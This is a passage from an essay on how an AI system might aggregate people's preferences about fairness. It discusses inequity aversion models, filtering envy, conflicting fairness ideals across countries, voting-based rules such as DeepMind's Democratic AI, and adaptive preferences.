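More often, people have their own view of what is fair. Suppose ten onlookers weigh Ann's and Ben's interests, decide that 4 each is fairer than 8 and 2, and would each gain 1 unit of preference satisfaction if the AI agreed. Counting only Ann's and Ben's payoffs, the unequal split wins by 10 to 8. Counting the onlookers as well, the equal split wins by 18 to 10. The onlookers have already taken Ann's and Ben's interests into account, so those interests enter the score once directly and again through each onlooker. If the onlookers had favored the unequal split, it would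 have won by 20 to 8. If they had trusted the AI to know what is fair, the reasoning would be circular.

Dworkin makes a related point about the 1967 repeal of English laws against homosexual relationships. Supporters argued that repeal was just, without appealing to how many people wanted it, and Dworkin thinks their case would have been equally strong if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed. Working out what justice requires by counting people's opinions about it leaves out their reasons for those opinions.

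The Charness-Rabin model shows that an AI can add up people's judgments of the whole distribution without circularity, because those judgments refer to payoffs and not to the AI's own score. Each person's utility in the model includes the total payoff and the lowest payoff, which together form a social welfare function. When the AI adds up the utilities, it counts that function once for every person. If both of the model's weights are one half, people's concern for their own payoffs supplies half of the weight on the total payoff in a group of two, but only about 2 percent in a group of 100. In a large group, the AI therefore mostly follows the group's shared view of a good distribution.

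In theory, Fehr-Schmidt utilities avoid the problem more fully, because Ben's dislike of having less than Ann concerns his own position and does not depend on any judgement about which outcome is best overall. But the α that researchers measure may include such judgements.

Dworkin describes a way to count opinions about justice without contradiction, though he thinks it changes what kind of theory utilitarianism is. People's political views, including Nazi ones, would count equally in choosing a constitution, which could then direct the government to satisfy only personal preferences. Similarly, an AI designer could let people vote on the welfare function and then exclude their views about fairness from the utilities it uses.

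### What a designer has to specify

Of the three complaints, only circularity is an error in every design it applies to. To avoid circularity, the designer has to define each preference in terms of payoffs, treatment or experiences, without referring to the AI's score or to what is fair overall. If people's utilities still include their own judgments of the distribution, the designer also has to decide how much onlookers should influence Ann's and Ben's shares.

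Counting inequity aversion and also giving priority to the worse off is a choice of weights if each has its own justification. The designer has to say whether α and β represent felt losses, and what evidence or moral argument supports the extra priority. The designer should also test the combined effect on simple cases. An AI that considers payoffs of 3.07 each as good as payoffs of 8 and 2 would give up about 39 percent of the total payoff for equality, and a designer who finds that excessive can weaken either adjustment. The welfare function must also give sensible results for negative utilities.

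The designer has to specify whether people's concern for others responds to those others' utility or to their payoffs, and whether it is equally strong toward everyone. Including or excluding equal concern for everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Unequal concern gives popular people more weight, which a designer may have reason to reject even though it isn't an arithmetical mistake. If the figures come from a survey about what people would pay, the questions must also state what everyone else would pay.

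## Removing envy and hostility before adding up

A designer can also refuse to count some preferences. Several writers who want public decisions or AI systems to satisfy preferences would first remove hostile ones, usually including envy. Since economists often read α as envy, such a filter would remove most of the penalty on inequality that leads the AI to choose option B. But α may also measure something the filter should keep, such as a justified complaint about unfair treatment.

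### The case for a filter

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, would correct some preferences and exclude others before adding up. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) first replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This corrects mistakes, but a calm and well-informed person can still be spiteful, so Harsanyi also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

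Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill. Goodwill toward Ben can oblige others to help him, but not to help him hurt Ann out of malice. Ben still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it. Harsanyi would have liked a general theory of which interests are legitimate, and noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had proposed the distinction, gave no clear criterion for it.

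This argument applies better to levelling down than to the choice between A and B. If the AI withholds Ann's treatment, Ben gains only relief at her loss. Option B gives him 4 units, and he can want those without wishing Ann harm.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out. Rights usually filter the output by ruling out certain results, however many people want them. Goodin thinks that is not enough, because a government that counts a degrading preference disrespects the people whom that preference degrades, even if a right later blocks the result.

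Goodin tries to justify the filter by people's own preferences, so that the government doesn't have to impose an outside standard. Someone who envies a friend may wish not to, and the government then respects that wish by ignoring the envy. People may also agree to give up their hostile preferences if others do the same. For example, they might rule out a preference for status goods once they see that pursuing them is self-defeating.

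These grounds apply to Ben's α only if he would disown it or trade it away. If he thinks a split of 10 and 0 is unjust, he will probably stand by his objection. Goodin also borrows Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. That argument does not depend on Ben's consent, but it applies only if his objection is hostile.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell extends the filter to AI. He models a person's utility as their own well-being plus a caring factor times another person's well-being. He calls a negative caring factor negative altruism and, citing Harsanyi, suggests that designers may reasonably disregard it. He tells of a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, animals and a child in a flood, but was happy because a neighbour had lost even more of his family. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a better-off neighbour's loss likewise raises the utility of anyone with a positive α.

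*Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk by Russell, proposes to "zero out" negative altruism, including pride and envy. The book more cautiously suggests giving them "little or no weight" and warns that they may be essential to people's self-esteem. Russell also allows for people who would accept a smaller total to avoid severe inequality. His filter would therefore have to remove Ben's envy of Ann but keep any general preference Ben has for a more equal outcome, even though both lower Ben's utility in option A.

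Other filters would remove more. Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences would arguably remove guilt as well as envy, and the AI would go back to choosing option A. Ng would ignore altruism and malice unless they affect the happiness of the person who feels them, so Ben's distress at the gap would still count, but a mere preference that Ann have less would not.

### What remains of the formula

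Deleting α raises Ben's utility in option A from −8.5 to 0 and leaves Ann's at 6.85, so option A now scores 6.85. The AI still prefers option B, which scores 8, but by a much smaller margin. The penalty for the gap in option A falls from 11.65 to 3.15. When everyone has the same parameters, deleting α multiplies the penalty by β/(α + β), which is 0.27 with Fehr and Schmidt's averages.

The table shows how the filter changes the results of several earlier examples.

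| | With α and β | With β only |
|---|---|---|
| Score of option A | −1.65 | 6.85 |
| Effect on the sum of one more unit for Ann | −0.165 | +0.685 |
| Equal income as good as an average of 100 with a Gini coefficient of 0.4 | 53 | 87 |
| Transfers if Ann has 8, Ben has 2 and half of each unit is lost on the way | Until each has 4 | None |

The filter prevents levelling down, but it also makes Ben's protection depend on Ann's guilt. The AI chooses option B only if her β is above 0.2, so Ann gets 10 if she feels no guilt but only 4 if she feels an average amount. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 30 percent of people have a β of 0, so the AI would choose option A for 30 percent of randomly drawn pairs, compared with 9 percent when it also counts envy.

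Russell notices a similar effect in his own model, where a selfish Alice typically ends up with more than a caring Bob because Bob's concern for her makes her well-being count for more. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this outcome, and that if Bob resented it, the model would need another term. But Harsanyi's list of exclusions includes resentment, so a designer who followed it would delete that term too.

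Removing Ann's pride can help Ben, but removing Ben's envy as well may cancel the benefit. Suppose Ann's pride in being ahead adds 3 units of welfare to option A and Ben's envy subtracts 3, leaving a total score of 10. If the AI deletes only Ann's pride, the score falls to 7 and the AI chooses option B. If it also deletes Ben's envy, the score returns to 10.

### Envy or a justified complaint

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy*, most philosophers distinguish envy from resentment. An envious person is pained at lacking something a rival has, while a resentful person also has a moral complaint. The political philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction, arguing that people who resent having less must think that others are ahead because of unjust institutions or someone's wrongdoing. Ben could have either feeling about Ann's 10, and either could produce the same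 α.

Rawls also considered whether envy should influence principles of justice. He imagined people choosing the principles without knowing their own place in society, and he assumed they would feel no envy, so they would care about how much they had regardless of what others had. This resembles deleting α. Rawls then asked whether the society they designed would provoke enough envy to undermine it. He thought very large gaps could damage the self-respect of people with less. He considered their envy excusable in that case and wrote that satisfying it would make them better off.

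If Rawls is right, α can reflect a real injury even when nobody has acted unjustly. A designer could count Ben's lost self-respect as part of his own welfare while ignoring his wish for Ann to have less. This would remove less than deleting α, but the designer would have to measure the lost self-respect separately.

Harsanyi's exclusion of resentment is harder to defend. Ben may resent the AI for leaving him with nothing when it could have given him 4. He is objecting to how the AI treated him and need not bear Ann any ill will, so the argument against helping one person hurt another gives no reason to exclude his resentment.

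Experiments suggest that complaints about treatment make up much of α. In a 1995 study by Sally Blount, people accepted smaller shares of money when a random device had chosen the division than when another player had chosen it and stood to gain. Suppose a responder insists on 30 percent from a person but would accept 10 percent from a random device. The formula for the ultimatum game gives the responder an α of 0.75 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. A designer who deleted the whole 0.75 as envy would mostly be deleting a reaction to the proposer's conduct.

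The part that remains with the random device may reflect the responder's belief that equal shares are fair however the division came about, rather than envy. The part that disappears can include unjustified complaints, since people can misjudge a proposer's motives.

Other experiments isolate hostility. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games, including money-burning games, that reveal a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself. It distinguishes this from punishing people who violate social norms. If Ben would pay to destroy Ann's money when she had done nothing wrong and he gained nothing by it, a designer would have more reason to suspect envy or spite, though Ben might still be acting on a belief that their shares should be equal.

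### What an AI could learn from behaviour

Russell doubts that an AI could easily separate envy from caring, and his formula shows why. Let Ben's own well-being be b and Ann's be a. If he cares about her with weight C and envies her with weight E, his utility is

b + C · a − E · (a − b) = (1 + E) · b + (C − E) · a

With a C of 0.6 and an E of 0.2, this is 1.2b + 0.4a. Dividing by 1.2 gives b + a/3 without changing any of his choices. Someone with a C of one third and no envy has the same utility. Deleting envy would give Ann's well-being a weight of 0.6 for the first person and one third for the second, even though the two always make the same choices.

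The Fehr-Schmidt formula partly avoids this problem because people reveal α when they are behind and β when they are ahead. But it still doesn't identify the motive behind α. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even an AI that favours simple explanations of behaviour cannot rule out some implausible ones, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. So the AI needs assumptions about how people think as well as a record of their choices.

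With such assumptions, some choices would be more informative than others. The AI could compare Ben's reactions to the same gap when a person caused it, when chance caused it and when nobody could have prevented it. It could also observe what he does when he has more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing whether egalitarians are merely envious, observes that envy doesn't arise when an inequality favours the person judging it. Someone who gives up money to help a person with less is therefore not acting from envy, at least in that choice.

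The smallest group in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, which disliked being behind but not being ahead, looks envious by this test. In broader population samples, many people dislike inequality in both directions, which suggests that some of their α comes from principle. The test is imperfect because a person can be envious when behind and guilty when ahead, and a selfish person can have a justified complaint.

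Envy can also have no effect on behaviour. The encyclopedia describes a "decent envier", who feels the pain of being behind but would not harm a rival even in secret, either out of affection or because doing so would be wrong. Such a person might have an α of 0 in every experiment and still suffer from the gap.

Asking people for their reasons would help, but envious people often find a moral complaint to justify their feelings. If Ben knew that the AI counted resentment and ignored envy, he would have another reason to call his feeling resentment. Votes can also hide people's motives. Goodin argues that people making a collective decision hold back their self-interested preferences and express public-spirited ones. He cites village meetings in Thailand, where people often changed how they planned to vote on public works as community values became more important during the discussion. An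 AI that learned from such votes would find fewer hostile preferences, but it could not tell whether the discussion had changed people's motives or only what they were willing to express.

Even if the AI knew Ben's motives perfectly, it would still have to decide which complaints to count. If it counts every sincere moral complaint, a mistaken one can reduce Ann's share. If it counts only justified complaints, it needs a standard of fairness to identify them, and the original proposal was meant to avoid needing one.

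### Taxation without respect for relative income

Economists have debated whether to apply the same filter when designing income taxes. People often care how much they consume relative to others. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a "welfarist" government, which counts that concern as part of people's welfare, with a "paternalist" one, which ignores it.

Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman find that the best tax rules for welfarist and paternalist governments are often very similar, even though the paternalist government ignores the harm people feel when they compare their consumption with others'. That harm is why a welfarist government typically sets higher marginal tax rates (the tax on an extra dollar of income).

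Suppose, for example, that everyone is alike, and 30 cents of the value that a worker gets from spending an extra dollar comes from comparison with others. The welfarist government taxes that dollar at 30 percent because the worker's spending lowers other people's relative standing by an amount worth 30 cents to them. The paternalist government counts neither their loss nor the worker's gain in standing. It counts only 70 cents of benefit from a dollar that the worker values at 100 cents, so it also sets a rate of 30 percent, to discourage overwork.

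In the 2014 version of the paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman identify two cases in which both governments can reach their ideal outcomes with the same formulas for marginal tax rates. In one, everyone compares themselves with the average and cares equally about relative consumption. In the other, people compare themselves only with others of their own type. Even in these cases, some differences remain if the government faces further constraints, such as being unable to observe how much each person can earn.

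Russell has a similar reason for worrying about pride and envy. He describes positional goods, which people value partly because they are scarce or better than what others have. Competition for these goods is largely zero-sum. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, interprets the suggestion to give envy less weight as a way to reduce the problems that such goods cause.

The tax result depends on people continuing to act on a concern that the government ignores. The paternalist government still has a reason to tax them, because it thinks they work too much in pursuit of status. Ann and Ben are not working or competing for anything, so an AI that ignores Ben's envy has no wasteful behaviour to correct and may leave him with less.

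## When people disagree about what is fair

An AI needs a standard for fair shares to tell a justified complaint from envy. The Fehr-Schmidt formula uses equal payoffs as the standard, even if Ann works all day and Ben does nothing. Many people would reject this but disagree about what should replace it. An AI that counts everyone's sense of fairness therefore has to combine conflicting views.

### Fair shares of what people produce

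Much of the early evidence for inequity aversion comes from games in which nobody has earned the money. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues point out in *Attitudes to inequality* (2022) that every common view of fairness recommends equal shares in that situation, so researchers cannot tell from these games which view a player holds.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, had 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school produce money before dividing it. Each student received 300 kroner, about 50 dollars, to invest in two games. A student's investments either doubled or quadrupled, at random. In each game, the students then worked in anonymous pairs, and each proposed how to divide what the pair had produced. A random draw determined which proposal was carried out.

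Suppose Ann invested 200 kroner at the high rate and Ben invested 100 at the low rate. Ann produced 800 kroner and Ben produced 200, or 8 units and 2 units if a unit is 100 kroner. The researchers considered three ideals:

- Strict egalitarians want equal shares whatever people did, so Ann should get 5.
- Libertarians want people to keep what they produced, so Ann should get 8.
- Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not their luck. Ann made two thirds of the total investment, so she should get 6.67.

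Most students gave away less than any of these ideals required, because they also wanted money for themselves. The average offer was 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of offers left the other person with nothing. To separate ideals from selfishness, the researchers looked at how offers changed with each person's investment and rate of return. They estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. These shares are rough, with standard errors between 7 and 9 percentage points, but leaving out any one ideal made the model fit much worse.

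The students do not seem to have chosen whichever ideal paid them most. If they had, they could have justified claiming an average of 59 percent when investments or returns differed, and 50 percent when they were the same. They kept 73 percent in the first case and 71 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Luck, merit and nationality

Later experiments asked people to divide money between strangers, which removes self-interest. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians as spectators. Each spectator decided how to divide $6 between two real online workers, one of whom had provisionally received all of it. Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked that worker, and others learned that the worker had been more productive.

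When luck caused the inequality, 53.5 percent of the Americans and 78.4 percent of the Norwegians divided the money equally. When productivity caused it, only 15.3 percent of the Americans and 35.6 percent of the Norwegians did. In a third version, luck again caused the inequality, but half of every dollar taken from the winner was lost, which hardly changed how many people chose equal shares.

The researchers used these choices to estimate how common each view was. The meritocrats in their study accept inequality due to productivity but not inequality due to luck, much like the liberal egalitarians in the earlier study.

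| Percentage of spectators | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3 | 35.6 |
| Meritocratic | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Libertarian | 29.4 | 13.8 |
| Other | 17.8 | 8.1 |

Each spectator made only one decision, so the figures come from comparing groups and do not show which ideal any individual holds. People may also mix principles. In a Swiss survey experiment, *From principles to practice*, about 2,000 respondents divided pay among three fictitious hospital employees. The employees differed in merit and also in need, which plays no part in the three ideals above.

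The same research group extended the design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World*, published in September 2026, finds that countries disagree mostly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Spectators worldwide left an average Gini coefficient of 0.37 when luck caused the inequality and 0.68 when productivity did, according to working paper figures reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, cautions in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since some cultures see meaning in everything that happens.

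### Whether people object to inequality at all

The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in a 2017 article that people object to unfairness rather than inequality, and often prefer unequal shares when those seem fair. Bloom illustrates this in *People Don’t Actually Want Equality. They Want Fairness* with an experiment in which children aged six to eight had to divide five erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room. Most said that the experimenter should throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. When they heard that one boy had done more work, they were happy to give him three and the other two.

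Bloom also cites a survey by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely in which Americans described an ideal distribution of wealth. Their ideal was far more equal than the actual distribution, but the richest fifth still had about three times as much as the poorest fifth.

*The poverty of psychology* (2017) replies that egalitarians never thought equal amounts of money mattered fundamentally. Many believe equality, properly understood, requires different outcomes when people make different choices. On that view, the children who gave one boy three erasers were applying a principle of equality, because they rewarded equal work equally.

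Whichever side is right about the word, equal shares are the wrong reference point for these children when one boy has worked harder. Cappelen and colleagues replace equal shares with a person's own ideal, m. If y is the amount that the person keeps and X is the total, utility falls by an amount proportional to

(y − m)²/2X

To use this formula, an AI would need to know each person's ideal and how the money came about. It would also have to correct for factual mistakes. Suppose a meritocrat thinks Ann should get 8 because she worked harder, when she was actually just lucky. Harsanyi's rule of correcting preferences for false beliefs would change this person's ideal to 5. A libertarian who also wants Ann to get 8 would still want that after learning she was lucky, because it makes no difference to a libertarian whether the money came from effort or luck. Better information can settle some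 of the disagreement, but not all.

### Adding up conflicting ideals

Ann has produced 8 of the 10 units and Ben 2. Of three observers who get nothing themselves, two think Ann's fair share is 5 units and one thinks it is 8. The payoffs total 10 however the AI divides the units, so the observers' preferences determine which division maximizes welfare.

If each observer loses utility equal to the square of the distance from their ideal, the total loss is

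2(x − 5)² + (x − 8)²

where x is Ann's share. The loss is 9 if Ann gets 5, 6 if she gets 6, and 18 if she gets 8. The minimum is at 6, the average of the three ideals, although none of the observers thinks 6 is fair.

If each observer's loss is the distance between Ann's share and their ideal, the total loss is 3 at a share of 5 and 4 at a share of 6. Raising Ann's share from 5 helps one observer and hurts two by the same amount each. The AI therefore chooses 5, the median (the middle value when the ideals are put in order), though it would choose differently under other assumptions.

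| Loss at a distance d from the ideal | Share that minimizes the total loss |
|---|---|
| d | 5 |
| d to the power 1.5 | 5.6 |
| d² | 6 |
| d³ | 6.2 |

As the power rises further, the answer approaches 6.5, halfway between the two extremes, because the most dissatisfied observers come to dominate the total.

Neither formula always favours the same person. In the investment example, the ideals for Ann's share are 5, 6.67 and 8. Using Cappelen and colleagues' estimates of how common each type is, squared losses give Ann the average, about 6.2, while losses proportional to distance give her the median, 6.67.

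Experiments give only limited help in choosing a formula. If a person's loss were proportional to the distance from their ideal, they would either keep everything or give exactly what the ideal required. About 30 percent of the Norwegian students chose something in between, which suggests that their losses grew faster than the distance. But the estimated shares of the three ideals hardly changed when the researchers tried other loss formulas. An AI can therefore learn a good deal from people's choices about which ideals they hold, but not exactly how to add up their dissatisfaction.

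The population also matters. Suppose Ann's 8 units came either entirely from luck or entirely from higher productivity, and that meritocrats would let her keep all 8 if it was productivity. The table applies the American and Norwegian figures to both cases, leaving out people with other views.

| Ann's share | Squared loss | Loss proportional to distance |
|---|---|---|
| United States, luck | 6.1 | 5 |
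| Norway, luck | 5.5 | 5 |
| United States, productivity | 7.4 | 8 |
| Norway, productivity | 6.8 | 8 |

With squared losses, Ann gets a different share for the same work depending on which country's views the AI counts. With proportional losses, she gets the same share either way, but only because the majority in both countries happens to hold the same ideal.

### A compromise or a mistake

A share of 6 can be a reasonable compromise. It leaves no observer more than 2 units from their ideal, while a share of 5 leaves one observer 3 units away. People who have to live together often accept terms that none of them would have chosen alone. If the AI cannot tell which ideal is correct, choosing 6 also avoids the largest possible error.

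Giving Ann 6 is harder to defend as an answer to the question the observers disagree about. She should get 8 if producing more entitles her to more, and 5 if it does not. Neither view supports 6. The observers' utilities contain these two incompatible views, and the result depends on a loss formula that is part of neither.

An advocate can reply that every public method must settle disagreement somehow. A designer who programs the AI to divide equally has sided with two of the observers, and one who programs it to reward production has sided with the third. Counting everyone's ideals at least gives each of them some influence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a separate principle of fairness would avoid controversy. But the advocate is now defending the sum as a fair way to make decisions, and so has to defend it against other decision procedures, such as voting.

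The designer also has to decide whom to ask. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2023) found that impartial observers largely agreed about how much people should contribute to a common project, while people with their own money at stake disagreed. Asking outsiders might therefore reduce conflict, although the American and Norwegian spectators were outsiders too and still disagreed. Asking an elite would change the result again. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that American MBA students were less likely than the general population to be strict meritocrats.

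### Strong feelings and unjust ideals

So far each observer's feelings have counted equally. Suppose instead that the observer who favours 8 cares four times as much as each of the others. With squared losses, Ann's share rises from 6 to 7. With losses proportional to distance, it rises from 5 to 8, because this observer outweighs the other two combined. People who care more intensely about fairness therefore have more influence over Ann and Ben's shares, whether or not they have better reasons.

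People seem to differ enormously in how much they care about fairness, beyond the differences in α and β that earlier experiments found. Cappelen and colleagues estimated how much weight each student gave to fairness relative to money. In their fitted distribution, a student at the 90th percentile gives fairness about 75 times as much weight as the median student does. If an AI used these weights when adding up people's welfare, the 1 percent who care most about fairness would have about 85 percent of the total influence.

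The data cannot support such a large difference. According to the fitted formula, a student who believes in equal shares and has 1,000 kroner to divide would give away about 370 kroner with the median weight, 487 with ten times that weight and 499 with a hundred times. The last two choices are nearly identical, so the size of the largest weights comes mostly from the shape of the distribution that the researchers assumed. If an AI estimated weights from similar choices, its estimates would be least reliable for the people who most influenced its decision.

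Asking people how strongly they feel would encourage them to exaggerate. Even if the AI ignores intensity and averages the ideals people report, the third observer can claim that Ann deserves all 10 units. This raises the average to 6.67, closer to the 8 units the observer really wants her to have.

Some sincere ideals of fairness are unjust. Suppose Ann and Ben produced 5 units each, so that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians all agree on equal shares, but one of three observers believes that Ben's caste entitles him to nothing. If losses are squared, Ann gets 6.67 units and Ben gets 3.33. If two of the three hold this belief, Ben gets 1.67. If losses are instead proportional to distance, the AI chooses the median ideal, so Ben gets his full 5 units when one observer is prejudiced and nothing when two are.

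Manski's broad concept of utility includes such ideals, and filtering out hostile preferences might not exclude them. Someone who believes in caste or racial privilege may bear Ben no malice and may think everyone benefits when people keep to their place.

A better test is whether an ideal treats people alike when they have done the same things. Meritocrats who favour Ann because she was more productive would favour Ben if he had been the more productive one, but the believer in caste would not. A designer could count only ideals that pass this test. This would exclude ideals that openly favour a caste or race, but not one that rewards land ownership where only one caste owns land. The designer would also be adopting a principle of fairness that does not come from people's utilities, since the believer in caste rejects it.

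### Voting on the rule

Voting removes the advantage of strong feelings, because each person has one vote. If the three observers vote on Ann's share and each prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal, a share of 5 beats any other by at least two votes to one. Exaggeration does not help the third observer, who is outvoted whether they ask for 8 or for 10. The drawback is that two people who barely care can overrule one who cares a great deal.

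In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used votes to train an AI that designs rules for sharing money. Groups of four people played an investment game online. One player started each round with 10 coins, and the other three started with equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them. Players tried two rules and voted for the one they preferred.

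The researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote like people. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes, and tested it on new human groups. They compared it with other rules, including a strict egalitarian rule, a libertarian rule that paid players according to how many coins they put in, and a liberal egalitarian rule that paid them according to the fraction of their own coins they put in. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, someone who gives 1 of 2 coins earns as much as someone who gives 5 of 10.

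The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three other rules. It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule but was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The AI's only goal was to win votes, and it had no principle of fairness or estimate of anyone's inequity aversion. But when one player starts rich and three start poor, a rule can win by favouring the three poor players, and the researchers acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority.

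In 2025, Koster and colleagues reported a related experiment in which an AI distributed resources from a common pool and players chose how much to give back. This time they trained the AI to maximize the players' total return instead of votes. The AI gave generously when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to people who had not reciprocated. This produced a larger surplus with more equal shares. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the AI's.

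Voting is less likely to give a clear answer when people disagree about what should be equal. Manski gives the example of a medical treatment that works better for one group than another. Suppose it cures 60 percent of patients in one group and 30 percent in the other. Treating everyone gives the groups equal access but unequal cure rates. Equalizing the cure rates at 30 percent means treating only half of the first group. The options don't lie on a single scale, so there is no median to choose, and majority votes can form a cycle. With three voters and three policies, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each by two votes to one.

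### Social choice in AI alignment

Developers of language models face the same problem when the people who judge a model's answers disagree. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model on their pooled comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that this method largely sidesteps the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, and they cite research showing that it can give minority groups too little weight.

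Under some procedures, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One is to hold a separate vote on each decision, counting only which option each person prefers and not how strongly. Another is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. With the three observers, Ann would get 5 with a probability of two thirds and 8 with a probability of one third. Her expected share is 6, the average of the three ideals, but she never gets 6. If losses are squared, the lottery's expected total loss is 12, twice the loss from giving her 6, but nobody can manipulate the lottery.

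Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, a model trained on pooled feedback behaves on average like a random dictatorship. If two thirds of annotators always prefer one answer and one third always prefer the other, the model gives the answers in roughly those proportions.

A designer can also apply the limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues allow. If no observer may end up more than 1.8 units from their ideal, Ann's share must lie between 6.2 and 6.8. Minimizing the sum of squared losses within that range gives 6.2, while protecting whichever observer is worst off gives 6.5. These limits protect minorities that the sum or a majority vote would override, but in the caste example they would also protect the prejudiced observer. Protecting Ben requires a limit on his own losses, which the designer has to set.

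## When the people treated unfairly do not mind or do not know

Without a limit on Ben's own losses, his protection depends on how much he minds being behind (his α) and how much others mind being ahead of him (their β). If all of these are zero, the penalty for inequity is zero, whatever anyone has done to him. A penalty based on felt experience is also zero if nobody knows about the gap.

### Who ends up with less

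Suppose the AI has one item that it cannot divide, worth 10 to either Ann or Ben. Both have a β of 0.3, but Ann has an α of 1 and Ben has an α of 0.2.

- If Ann gets the item, her utility is 7 and Ben's is −2, for a sum of 5.
- If Ben gets the item, his utility is 7 and Ann's is −10, for a sum of −3.

The item is worth the same to Ann and to another person, and neither has done more to earn it. The AI gives it to Ann because she would mind missing out more than the other person would.

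In general, the sum is 10 × (1 − the winner's β − the loser's α), so the item goes to whoever has the larger α − β. Feeling guilty about being ahead therefore also puts a person at a disadvantage. If Ann and Ben had the same α but Ben felt more of this guilt, the item would still go to Ann.

In larger groups, the AI would disadvantage the people who mind it least. Suppose there are nine doses of a vaccine for ten people. The person left out is behind everyone else and loses α times the value of a dose. Each of the others is ahead of only one person and loses a ninth of β times that value, so the choice depends mainly on the α of the person left out. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 30 percent of people have an α of 0. A random group of ten includes at least one of them 97 percent of the time, and the AI would then leave out someone with an α of 0.

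If the AI scores each decision separately, it will leave the same person out every time. Tracking what each person has already received helps, because once Ann has one item, giving the next one to Ben makes total welfare 20, while giving Ann both makes it only 10. This doesn't help if Ben's α and Ann's β are both zero, because every division of the items then scores 20.

A utilitarian can compare choosing Ann to giving the only painkiller to the patient in more pain. If Ann would suffer more from going without, giving her the item prevents the greater suffering. The comparison is less convincing if Ben minds less because others have passed him over many times. Suppose his α falls from 0.2 to 0 as he gets used to losing. The sum when Ann gets the item then rises from 5 to 7, although Ben still gets nothing.

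### Preferences that adapt to disadvantage

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how people stop wanting what they cannot have. *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, who doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because they are out of reach, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he thinks people form them unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting what they cannot have.

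In *Sour Grapes*, Elster also argues that a utilitarian theory gives no guidance if preferences adapt completely, since any choice would then satisfy them. Suppose Ann and Ben would each come to prefer whatever division the AI made. Ben would then be as satisfied with 0 as with 4.

Amartya Sen was more concerned with long-term deprivation. In his 1979 lecture, he returns to the disabled person who gets less utility from any given income, but now supposes that this person is no worse off than others in total utility, perhaps because of a cheerful disposition or low aspirations. A rule that gives priority to the lowest utility would then do nothing for the disabled person either. A more egalitarian welfare function can correct how the AI combines utilities, but it can't account for a disadvantage that those utilities don't reflect.

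The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a case closer to inequity aversion in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in the Indian state of Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Unlike the fox, who stops wanting the grapes, Jayamma could still want more money. But she had stopped objecting to being paid less than the men, much as if her α had fallen to zero.

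The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to law. Legal rules influence what people want by affecting what they own and can expect, so a legislature cannot defend a discriminatory rule just by pointing out that its victims do not object. They might object if they had grown up under a different rule. The same reasoning applies to an AI that learns α from people who have lived with unequal shares. Adaptation can also raise α among the advantaged. If Ann has always received the item, she may regard it as hers and resent losing it, which gives the AI another reason to keep giving it to her. All of this can happen without the AI trying to change what anyone minds.

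### Women's job satisfaction

If people adapt to disadvantage, disadvantaged groups should report more satisfaction than we would expect from their circumstances. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly by studying women's job satisfaction.

Clark, in *Job Satisfaction and Gender* (1997), found that British women were more satisfied with their jobs than men, even though their jobs were generally worse in pay and other respects. Clark favored the explanation that women expected less. In support of this, he found no such difference among workers who were young or highly educated, whose mothers had had professional jobs, or who worked mostly with men. He predicted that the difference would disappear as women's position improved.

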